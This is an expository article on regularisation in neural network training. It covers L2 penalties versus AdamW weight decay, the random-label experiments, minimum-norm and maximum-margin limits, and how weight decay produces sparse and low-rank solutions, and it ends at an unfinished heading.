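# Implicit regularisation and weight-norm control in neural network training: what regularisation does and does not determine about learned solutions

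## Background: many weight settings fit the same data

In machine learning, regularisation covers everything that steers training towards some solutions and away from others that fit the data equally well. It matters for large neural networks because they can fit their training data in an enormous number of ways, which give different answers on new inputs. Engineers regularise deliberately when they, for example, add a small penalty on the size of the network's weights. The training procedure also has a regularising effect that nobody designed, through the update rule, the size and noisiness of the steps, or the initial weights. Researchers still dispute how much each of these contributes and what exactly it determines.

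A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. The formula turns an input, say the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, say one score for each of ten kinds of object. The training data are example inputs together with the right answers, and the training loss is a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from those answers, averaged over the examples. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss bit by bit. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, and then moves every weight a little way in the direction that brings the loss down:

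w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the vector of all the weights, L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which reduces computation but adds noise; this is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Because a network could score well on the training examples by memorising them, researchers test it on held-out examples, which are not used in training.

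### A surface of solutions

A toy model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 2. The loss is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, which is a line of weight settings. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all lie on this line, but on the new input (1, 0) they output 2, 1 and 0 respectively.

The same counting works for real networks. Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, which normally removes one degree of freedom. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for a smooth network with n weights, d training examples and one output number, the zero-loss settings form a surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. This theorem does not guarantee that any zero-loss settings exist, but Cooper also proved that they do for a class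 of networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. At a typical point on the surface, the loss curves upwards in d directions and is flat, to second order, in the other n − d. Plain gradient descent stops when it reaches the surface, because the gradient there is zero, so where it stops depends on where it started and the path it took.

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network puts more probability on the right class, and never quite reaches zero. For classifiers, an interpolating solution therefore means one that puts every training example in its right class. The counting argument still holds, since any change to the weights that leaves the outputs on the training examples unchanged also leaves the loss unchanged. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) puts the number of directions for such changes at K − N or more, for K weights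 and N data points. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained one image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on 50,000 images in ten classes. Even with ten equations per image, more than 1.1 million directions remain free.

Some of this freedom has no effect on the network's behaviour. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight vector but not the function. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), a network with only as many units as it needs to reach zero loss has isolated zero-loss solutions, one for each ordering of the units, and adding one unit per layer joins them into a single connected surface. Two points on that surface may therefore compute the same function with the units reordered, or they may disagree on new inputs, as the toy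 solutions do.

### Penalties, weight decay and what Adam does to them

Explicit regularisation is a term or rule that someone adds to training on purpose to favour some solutions. The commonest is the L2 penalty, which replaces the loss L(w) with

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the weight norm, the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and λ sets the strength. On the toy line, a very small penalty picks out (1, 1), the minimum-norm solution. Implicit regularisation is a preference that comes from the optimiser, its settings or the starting point, with no penalty added. The toy model has that too. Its gradient always pushes both weights by the same amount, so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while from (1, −1) it ends at (2, 0).

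Weight decay is a rule about steps: shrink every weight by the factor (1 − ηλ) each time. For plain gradient descent it is the same thing as the L2 penalty, and one line of algebra, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) write out, is enough to see it. The gradient of the penalty is λw, so a step on the penalised loss is

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The equality holds for unmodified SGD only. It already fails once the optimiser has momentum, a running average of past gradients, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out, and it fails more seriously for Adam, a widely used optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

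m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how long the averages remember, the hats mark a correction for starting both at zero, and ε prevents division by zero. With an L2 penalty, g is ∇L(w) + λw, so the penalty passes through both averages and Adam divides it by √v̂ along with everything else. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed taking it out. Their variant, AdamW, computes m and v from ∇L(w) alone and shrinks the weights separately:

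w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Suppose two weights both equal 1 and their loss gradients fluctuate around zero, with typical size 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The fluctuations roughly cancel in m, leaving λw, while √v̂ stays near 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. For small λ, the L2 penalty therefore shrinks the first weight by about ηλ/10 per step and the second by about 10ηλ, which is 100 times as much. AdamW shrinks both by ηλ. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no single L2 coefficient reproduces weight decay for an optimiser that rescales different weights differently, so tuning λ cannot remove the mismatch.

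It is less clear whether the difference matters for accuracy. Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupling gave a 15% relative improvement in Adam's test error on image classification. Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, found no gain over a sufficiently tuned L2 penalty on translation and Atari games. They attributed the difficulty with L2 to Adam averaging the loss and penalty gradients together, which can let the penalty overwhelm the loss. A version of Adam with separate averages for each did as well as AdamW, so their evidence suggests that the main benefit of decoupling is easier tuning.

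The analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests that AdamW behaves less like minimising a penalised loss and more like minimising the original loss with no weight allowed to exceed 1/λ in size, though they could not prove convergence. At λ = 0.1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the typical value for training language models, each weight would be able to range from −10 to 10. This limits the largest weight, so theorems about small Euclidean norm do not automatically apply. Software libraries have often labelled an L2 penalty "weight decay", which adds to the confusion.

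### When the size of the weights matters

What a penalty on weight norm can do also depends on how the output responds to a rescaling of the weights. A homogeneous network is one whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c. A single unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones (a ReLU) is an example, with weights a and b and any c > 0:

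f(x) = a · max(0, bx)

(ca) · max(0, cbx) = c² · a · max(0, bx)

Scale-invariant weights can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the loss. Dividing by the norm has this effect:

f(x) = (w·x) / ‖w‖

(cw·x) / ‖cw‖ = (w·x) / ‖w‖

Normalisation layers do much the same in real networks. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the batch average from each unit's signal and divides the result by the signal's spread over the batch, so rescaling the unit's incoming weights has no effect on the normalised signal.

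When a homogeneous classifier already gets every training example right, scaling up its weights makes its scores more confident and lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty the norm can grow indefinitely. Shrinking scale-invariant weights does not change the function, so weight decay can act on them only through the effective learning rate, which is how far each step moves the weights relative to their norm.

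### The random-label experiments

Until the mid-2010s, the standard explanation for why a penalty helps was that it shrinks the set of functions a model can reach, so that a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be a fluke. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the labels in two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes), with random ones. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a model can fit the training set only by memorising it. The researchers left the architectures, the optimiser and its settings unchanged. They switched explicit regularisation off in most of these runs and compared results with it on and off in separate runs.

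The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Test accuracy was at chance. The table gives the reported figures, in per cent, for training without data augmentation or dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

| Network | Test accuracy, weight decay on | Test accuracy, weight decay off | Training accuracy on random labels, weight decay off |
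|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 |
| Same, no batch normalisation | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 67.18 | 59.80 | 95.20 |

With weight decay, the Inception network and the fully connected networks still memorised the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, while AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered the fit to random labels from 95.20% to 87.81%, so the network still memorised most of them.

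On the true labels, weight decay changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, including the runs with randomly cropped images. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where weight decay alone added 7.4 points and all the regularisers together added about 18. Later accounts sometimes overlook this difference. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) cites the experiments for a gain of roughly 1–2% on ImageNet, which is closer to the CIFAR-10 results.

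Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary for good generalisation nor sufficient by itself. Their experiments do rule out the explanation that a large network can express almost anything but SGD only ever reaches a small, simple subset. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if the reachable subset were that small, random labels should have produced high training error, which did not happen.

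A penalty can affect what a network learns from real data even if the network can still memorise noise under it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows steeply with the order of each term. This model fits pure noise, so it would memorise the data in the random-label test even with its regulariser switched on. But when it is fitted to points on a straight line, it returns the line, because every wigglier fit has a larger penalty.

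Comparing training with and without weight decay on true labels gives better evidence about the penalty, and suggests that it plays a modest role on CIFAR-10 at the strengths Zhang and colleagues tried. But removing the penalty leaves the optimiser, the starting point and the architecture in place. They suspected that SGD acts as an implicit regulariser, by analogy with linear models, but they trained all these networks with versions of SGD, so their experiments could not isolate its effect.

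Wilson also denies that the result called for new theory. An old bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate function h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

where n is here the number of examples and P(h) is a weight given to each function before seeing the data. A flexible model costs nothing extra as long as the function it ends up with had a high P(h), for example because it compresses into a small file. Sterkenburg and colleagues are unimpressed by appeals to the simplicity of an individual model, since what counts as simple depends on the encoding. The bound does apply to individual models, but it holds for any weighting fixed in advance, and it is useful only if training lands on functions which that weighting happened to favour. Why training lands there is the question this leaves standing.

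### Three questions inside "determine"

A claim that weight decay or SGD "determines" what a network learns can mean different things. One is that it determines which function the network computes, on new inputs as well as training inputs. Held-out tests provide evidence about this, but only for the kind of input they contain.

Test accuracy is a poor guide to the internal structure that computes a network's function. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can be surprisingly dissimilar inside. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks were trained on randomly labelled images and then on new images with real labels. Under some settings, the first task helped with the second because the network had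 picked up structure in the images. Under others, it hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

The claim may instead be about when a given function appears. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised only part of the labels and measured accuracy on held-out images during training. It peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network memorised the noise. They also found that explicit regularisers, especially dropout, could limit memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Timing can also mislead when performance improves late, as in grokking, where good held-out performance arrives long after the network has fitted the training data. If stronger weight decay makes it arrive sooner, that is evidence about speed, and the network might have learned the same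 function without any decay, given enough steps.

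## What a very small L2 penalty selects

All interpolating solutions have zero training loss, so the training loss alone cannot distinguish between them. With an L2 penalty, however small the positive coefficient λ, the penalised loss is lower among them for solutions with smaller weight norms. A penalty too weak to noticeably worsen the fit can therefore still determine which interpolating solution has the lowest penalised loss.

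*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces the squared-norm penalty to work by Tikhonov in 1963 and by Hoerl and Kennard in 1970 on least-squares problems with unstable solutions. Krogh and Hertz formalised its use in neural networks in 1991.

### Regression: the smallest weights that fit

Suppose the loss is squared error and at least one weight setting fits every example exactly. Let w* be a minimum-norm solution, and let w_λ be a global minimiser of L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². The penalised loss at w_λ cannot be higher than at w*, where the training loss is zero, so

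L(w_λ) + (λ/2)‖w_λ‖² ≤ (λ/2)‖w*‖²

Neither term on the left is negative, so each is at most the right-hand side. The bound on the penalty term gives ‖w_λ‖ ≤ ‖w*‖ at every λ, so the minimisers stay inside a fixed ball. The bound on the loss term gives L(w_λ) ≤ (λ/2)‖w*‖², which goes to zero with λ. Any limit point of the minimisers as λ → 0 therefore fits the data and has norm at most ‖w*‖. Since no interpolating solution has a smaller norm than w*, that limit point is also a minimum-norm solution.

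Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, use essentially this argument for networks with one hidden layer. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, prove a version for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that also covers problems where the lowest possible loss is above zero. Their minimisers converge only "up to subsequences", because w_λ may keep switching between solutions as λ falls if several share the minimum norm. The argument also does not depend on the Euclidean norm. A lemma in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) replaces it with any continuous penalty R, provided each penalised problem has a single minimiser and these minimisers stay bounded. The limit then has the smallest R among the parameter settings with the lowest loss.

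The argument requires that some finite weight setting reach the lowest loss. Martinet and Bungert constructed a function that networks with two hidden layers, of four and six units, can approximate arbitrarily closely but never match. As the approximations converge to the function, the weight norm goes to infinity. Their example involves fitting a function and its slopes over a whole region, and they leave open whether the same can happen with finitely many training examples.

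### Three weights and one training example

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, uses a model small enough to solve by hand. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and its only training example is the input (1, 1, 1) with target 3. With an L2 penalty, the quantity to minimise is

½(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

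(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3) + λwᵢ = 0

The bracket is the same in all three equations, so the three weights are equal. If w is their common value, then 3w − 3 + λw = 0, and

w = 3/(3 + λ)

Each weight is 0.75 at λ = 1 and 0.997 at λ = 0.01. In the limit, the solution is (1, 1, 1).

It helps to separate what the size of λ does from what its mere presence does. Writing s for the sum of the weights,

w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = s²/3 + (w₁ − s/3)² + (w₂ − s/3)² + (w₃ − s/3)²

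The loss depends only on s, so the last three terms can shrink without changing it. Any positive λ therefore makes them zero at the minimum, where the weights are equal. The size of λ affects only how far s falls short of 3.

Whether (1, 1, 1) is a good answer depends on the rule that produced the data. If the rule is addition, the model is nearly right on new inputs. At λ = 0.01, it outputs 7.97 for (2, 5, 1), where the true answer is 8. If the rule is 3x₁, it outputs 1.99 for (0, 1, 1), where the true answer is 0. Both rules give 3 on the training input, so the training data can't be used to tell which is correct. Musat describes the model as learning addition, and tested a two-weight version on random inputs labelled with their sums. If the test labels had been 2x₁, the same trained model would have failed.

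The solution that a very small L2 penalty selects depends even on the units of the inputs, although changing units adds no information. Suppose someone records the first input in units ten times smaller, so that the training input becomes (10, 1, 1). The model can still express the same functions, but the minimum-norm solution is now about (0.294, 0.029, 0.029). In the original units, this is the function 2.94x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.03x₃, which is close to 3x₁.

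Unpenalised gradient descent from zero also ends at (1, 1, 1), so finding weights near that point after training does not prove that a penalty produced them.

### Classification: the largest margin

A classifier trained with cross-entropy has no w* to compare against. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Multiplying the weights of such a network by c multiplies its output by c^a, where a is a fixed power. With two classes, an example whose correct class outscores the other by g adds log(1 + e^(−g)) to the loss, which is 0.313 when g = 1. If a = 2, as for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, doubling the weights raises g from 1 to 4 and cuts this loss to 0.018, and tripling them raises g to 9 and cuts it to about 0.0001.

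A penalty restores a minimiser, because making the weights very large now adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. But Wei and colleagues prove that the norm of this minimiser goes to infinity as λ goes to 0. The three-weight model can illustrate this if its output on (1, 1, 1) is now the gap between the right class and the wrong one. The three penalised weights are again equal, and they grow slowly but without limit as λ shrinks, from 1.41 at λ = 0.01 to 2.73 at λ = 0.0001 and 4.13 at λ = 0.000001.

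The limit therefore has to describe the weights apart from their length. The margin of a network is its smallest gap, over the training examples, between the score of the right class and the best wrong one. The normalised margin is the same gap with the weights rescaled to norm 1. Let γ* be the largest normalised margin that the network can achieve on the training set, and suppose that γ* > 0, so that some weight setting classifies every example correctly. If γ_λ is the normalised margin of a global minimiser of the penalised cross-entropy, the theorem of Wei and colleagues is that

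γ_λ → γ* as λ → 0

The result holds for homogeneous networks of any depth and width. It is also the counterpart of the regression result. A network with normalised margin γ needs a weight norm of γ^(−1/a) to give every example a gap of at least 1, so maximising the normalised margin is the same as finding the smallest weights that achieve that gap.

The proof compares two networks of equal norm. Let ρ be the norm of the penalised minimiser, and stretch the maximum-margin weights to the same norm. Both now have the same penalty, so the minimiser must have a cross-entropy at least as low. At norm ρ, the examples with the smallest gap dominate the cross-entropy, which is roughly e^(−ρ^a γ) for a network with normalised margin γ. For n training examples and k classes, working through the constants gives approximately

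γ* − γ_λ ≤ log(n(k − 1)) / ρ^a

Since ρ grows without limit as λ falls, the right-hand side vanishes.

This inequality also indicates roughly how small λ must be. With 50,000 images in ten classes, the logarithm is about 13. The bound is therefore uninformative until the maximum-margin network, at norm ρ, separates every training example by more than 13, at which point no example has a loss above about 0.00002. Networks that finish training at a more ordinary loss could be some distance from the limit. Wei and colleagues' result for approximate minimisers is much looser. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a sufficiently small λ, a penalised loss within a factor of two of the minimum guarantees a normalised margin of at least γ*/20.

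A large margin is useful because Wei and colleagues' bound on the test error shrinks as γ*√n grows. The benefit therefore depends on the data, as it did for three-number addition. They constructed a case where the benefit is large. Each input has d coordinates, and all but the first two are random noise. In one class, the first coordinate is ±1 and the second is 0; in the other, these are swapped. Four ReLU units that use only these two coordinates separate the classes with a large margin, and the penalised minimiser can learn the task from a number of examples proportional to d. A method that learns only how to combine fixed random features needs on the order of d² examples. Very wide networks behave like this method when trained without a penalty from certain starting points.

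They also trained two networks from identical starting weights, one with a small penalty and one without, on 200 synthetic examples labelled by a network with ten hidden units. Training error reached zero within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, the penalised networks had larger normalised margins and better test accuracy, averaged over 20 trials. However, the starting weights were large, and without a penalty the hidden units hardly changed which examples they responded to, so the penalty was unusually likely to help in this set-up.

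The theorem also helps predict the internal structure of trained networks. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use maximum-margin solutions as a stand-in for small-λ minimisers, and derive from them the Fourier features of networks trained on modular addition.

### Global minimisers and where training stops

Both limits describe global minimisers, but training only follows the slope of the loss downhill and may not reach one. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) points out that convergence to the minimum-norm solution is guaranteed only if training reaches a global minimiser of the penalised loss.

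Theorists can often show the weaker result that training ends at a KKT point. The constrained problem is to minimise ½‖w‖² while keeping every example's gap at 1 or more. At a KKT point, every gap satisfies that constraint, and w is a sum of the gradients of the gaps, with coefficients that are never negative and are zero for any example whose gap exceeds 1. These are first-order conditions, like a zero gradient in an unconstrained problem, and a point can meet them without being the best solution. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting which examples a network was trained on, shows that w is also a non-negative combination of those gradients wherever the gradient of the penalised logistic loss is zero. Such a point need not be a global minimiser either.

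How much this matters depends on the architecture. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) studied the KKT points that training approaches when there is no penalty. In fully connected linear networks, these points are always global optima of the margin problem. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they may not even be local optima, and Vardi and colleagues found a training set on which training from random starting weights leads to such a point with positive probability.

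This can happen with two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class, and a network of two ReLU units. Suppose one unit starts pointing straight down. It is inactive on both inputs, so it receives no gradient from the loss, and the penalty shrinks it to zero. If the other unit starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, it must fit both examples alone. It settles along (0, 1), where it responds only to the small second coordinate, and needs a squared norm of 8 to give both examples a gap of 1. If each unit fitted one example, a total squared norm of 3.88 would be enough. The normalised margin is therefore limited to 0.125, although the network could reach 0.258, and making λ smaller does not help.

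Training also has to last longer as λ gets smaller, or the penalty will have little effect on the solution. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that over any fixed training time, the penalised path approaches the unpenalised one as λ goes to 0.

### Ties that the penalty leaves

Even with the penalty, more than one weight setting usually reaches the global minimum, but the penalty does remove one kind of ambiguity. In a ReLU unit a · max(0, bx), dividing a by any positive number and multiplying b by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so without a penalty the unit has infinitely many equivalent settings, some with very large weights. These settings differ in norm. If ab = 4, then a = 4 and b = 1 give a squared norm of 17, while a = b = 2 gives 8. The penalty therefore favours units whose incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size.

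Other symmetries leave the norm alone, and an L2 penalty cannot choose between the settings they connect. Reordering m hidden units gives up to m! weight settings with the same function and the same norm. Linear networks with two weight matrices have a continuous version of this. For any rotation matrix Q,

(W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

and rotating a matrix does not change its Frobenius norm. Two such networks can agree on every input while no hidden unit in one matches any hidden unit in the other. Someone who inspects individual units would then find differences that have no bearing on the output.

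Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input number. When the number of hidden units, m, is large, the best parameter settings form a set of dimension 2m − 2 without a penalty and m − 2 with a moderate one. For 1,024 units, the penalty reduces the dimension from 2,046 to 1,022. The settings that remain all compute the same function but divide it among the units differently.

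Different functions can also tie for the smallest norm. One example is the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on the input (1, 1) with target 2, where each weight is a product of two parameters, w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂. Setting all four parameters to 1 gives (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), and setting a₁ = b₁ = √2 and a₂ = b₂ = 0 gives (2, 0). Both solutions have a squared parameter norm of 4, the smallest of any interpolating solution, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2. If w₁ and w₂ were trained directly, (1, 1) would be the only minimum-norm solution.

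### When the penalty is not small

A larger λ makes the weights smaller but the fit worse. In the three-weight regression model, λ = 1 lowers the output on the training input from 3 to 2.25. A falling penalised loss therefore doesn't prove that the fit is improving. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the fall may come from the norm term.

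The weights of that linear model shrink as λ grows but never reach zero. In a network with more than one layer, a large enough λ can make all-zero weights optimal. For example, suppose the unit a · max(0, bx) is trained on the input 1 with target 3. Compared with all-zero weights, a positive product ab lowers the loss ½(ab − 3)² by at most 3ab, which is never more than 3(a² + b²)/2. The penalty adds λ(a² + b²)/2. When λ is at least 3, the penalty is therefore at least as large as any reduction in loss, so a = b = 0 is optimal and the network outputs zero for every input.

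Eshima and Yamada prove a similar result for wide ReLU networks whose output is divided by a factor α that grows with the width. If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/α, then for a wide enough network the only global minimiser has all weights equal to zero. They tested training in this regime on several datasets, including one on yacht hydrodynamics. With λ above 1/α, SGD drove the weights to zero as predicted. AdamW did not, which is unsurprising because its weight decay is not equivalent to an L2 penalty. But Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty did not drive them to zero either, even after a million passes through the data, although zero was the only global minimiser of its loss. Eshima and Yamada leave the reason open.

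## How a penalty on weights produces sparse and low-rank solutions

Two networks that can compute the same functions can learn different ones under the same L2 penalty. For example, suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on the input (2, 1) with target 2. If training adjusts w₁ and w₂ directly, the minimum-norm solution is (w₁, w₂) = (0.8, 0.4). If each weight is instead a product of two trained parameters, w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂, the solution that minimises the norm of those parameters has (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0), which ignores the second input. On the input (0, 1), the first model outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0.

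### Why products favour zeros

For a single weight a = uv, the square (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative. Expanding it gives

(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |uv| = |a|

with equality when |u| = |v| = √|a|. Minimising L(uv) + (λ/2)(u² + v²) over both factors therefore gives the same a as minimising L(a) + λ|a|. The L2 penalty on the factors acts as an L1 penalty, a penalty on absolute size, on their product.

L1 penalties produce sparse solutions, in which many weights are exactly zero. An L1 penalty λ|a| pushes a weight a toward zero with constant strength λ, however small the weight gets, so a weight at zero stays there unless the loss gradient on it is larger than λ in magnitude. An L2 penalty λa²/2 pushes with strength λ|a|, which weakens as the weight shrinks, so even a small loss gradient at zero keeps the weight from being exactly zero.

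The preference for sparsity gets stronger with more factors. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an L2 penalty on the K factors of a weight a acts as a penalty on |a|^(2/K), which gets closer to counting the non-zero weights as K grows. The paper also gives a two-dimensional example where the L1 penalty fails to find a sparse solution and a higher K succeeds. Suppose that every point within distance 1 of (1, 1) has zero loss. The L1 penalty selects (0.29, 0.29), whose absolute values add up to 0.59, over the sparse point (1, 0), whose absolute values add up to 1. With four factors, the penalty adds up square roots instead, which gives 1.08 for (0.29, 0.29) and 1 for (1, 0), so it selects (1, 0).

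Extra factors also make training harder. Suppose the loss is (x − 1)² with x = y³, and training starts at y = −1. The gradient with respect to y contains the factor y², which vanishes at zero. Xu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small steps never crosses zero to reach the solution at y = 1.

### The matrix version

Any matrix W can be written as a sum of terms σᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ, where the qᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the pᵢ, and the numbers σᵢ ≥ 0 are the singular values. Each term multiplies the input's component along qᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along pᵢ. The rank of W is the number of non-zero singular values, the nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is their sum, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares.

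If W = UVᵀ, then σᵢ = pᵢᵀUVᵀqᵢ, and the scalar argument gives

σᵢ ≤ ½(‖Uᵀpᵢ‖² + ‖Vᵀqᵢ‖²)

Summing over i gives ‖W‖∗ ≤ ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²). Equality holds when the columns of U are √σᵢpᵢ and those of V are √σᵢqᵢ. If U and V have enough columns, an L2 penalty on them therefore acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, which is an L1 penalty on the product's singular values.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald worked out the consequences for a linear network with two layers in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024). With suitably standardised inputs, a target singular value s becomes s − λ in the trained network, or zero if λ is larger than s. A single matrix with the same penalty would shrink it to s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. At λ = 0.5, the two formulas give:

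| Singular value of the target | Product of two matrices | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |

The product has rank 3 and the single matrix has rank 5. As λ goes to zero, however, all five singular values are nonzero in both models, because fitting the data requires them. A very small penalty can only remove directions that the data do not constrain. Among the interpolating solutions, it selects one with the smallest nuclear norm, which often has low rank but need not have the lowest.

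An L2 penalty favours low-rank solutions more strongly in deeper linear networks, just as it favours sparse solutions more strongly when there are more scalar factors. According to *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025), an L2 penalty on L matrices acts on the singular values σᵢ of their product through the sum of σᵢ^(2/L).

### Kinks in a ReLU network

A ReLU network with one hidden layer also contains products of weights. With a single input x, each hidden unit contributes a · max(0, bx + c). This function is flat on one side of x = −c/b and has slope ab on the other, so the unit adds a kink where the slope changes by |ab|. If the penalty covers a and b but not the bias c, it acts as an L1 penalty on these changes of slope. If no two units have a kink at the same point, the smallest penalty for a given function is λ times the sum of the absolute changes in its slope.

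The penalty usually favours solutions with few kinks, because a wiggle that the data do not require has to bend one way and then back. But it measures the total amount of bending, so solutions with different numbers of kinks can have the same penalty. For example, the function max(0, x − 1.5) passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5) with one kink, where the slope rises by 1. Connecting the points with straight lines takes two kinks, at x = 1 and x = 2, where the slope rises by 0.5 each time. The total change in slope is 1 in both cases, but at x = 1.5 the first function outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.25.

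The effect depends on training both layers. If b and c stay fixed at random values, only a is trained, and the penalty becomes an ordinary L2 penalty on the output weights, which tends to spread the bending over many small kinks.

### Attention layers

Matrix products also occur in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector. Its attention layers decide how much information to pass from one token to another, based on the score

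xᵢᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q xⱼ

where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K the key matrix. A value matrix and an output matrix then transform the information that passes. The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, and the value and output matrices also act as a product. An L2 penalty on the four matrices is therefore at least as large as a nuclear-norm penalty on the two products.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the L2-penalised loss is also a local minimum of the nuclear-norm version, for any differentiable loss, once the rank limit set by the matrix sizes is taken into account. They also show that the two penalties become equal long before training converges. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product ABᵀ, then very small gradient steps change the factors at the rates

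dA/dt = −GB − λA

dB/dt = −GᵀA − λB

The terms containing G cancel in the time derivative of AᵀA − BᵀB, so this difference shrinks as e^(−2λt). When the difference is zero, the L2 penalty equals the nuclear-norm penalty. Without weight decay, the difference keeps its initial value.

The equivalence holds for AdamW only under simplifying assumptions, so the experiments matter more. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million weights on text and varied the decay on the attention layers separately. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95% of the total. This fraction fell as the decay increased, both in these models and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

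Weight decay on the attention layers had little effect on the language model's quality. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. With λ = 0.1 on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, perplexity was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 at λ = 0.1 and 11.70 at λ = 0.25. Decay on the feed-forward layers had a larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention held at 0.1, lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52. Most of the benefit of weight decay in this experiment therefore came from the feed-forward layers, where the nuclear-norm identity does not apply because there is a nonlinearity between the matrices.

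### Low rank from forgetting old gradients

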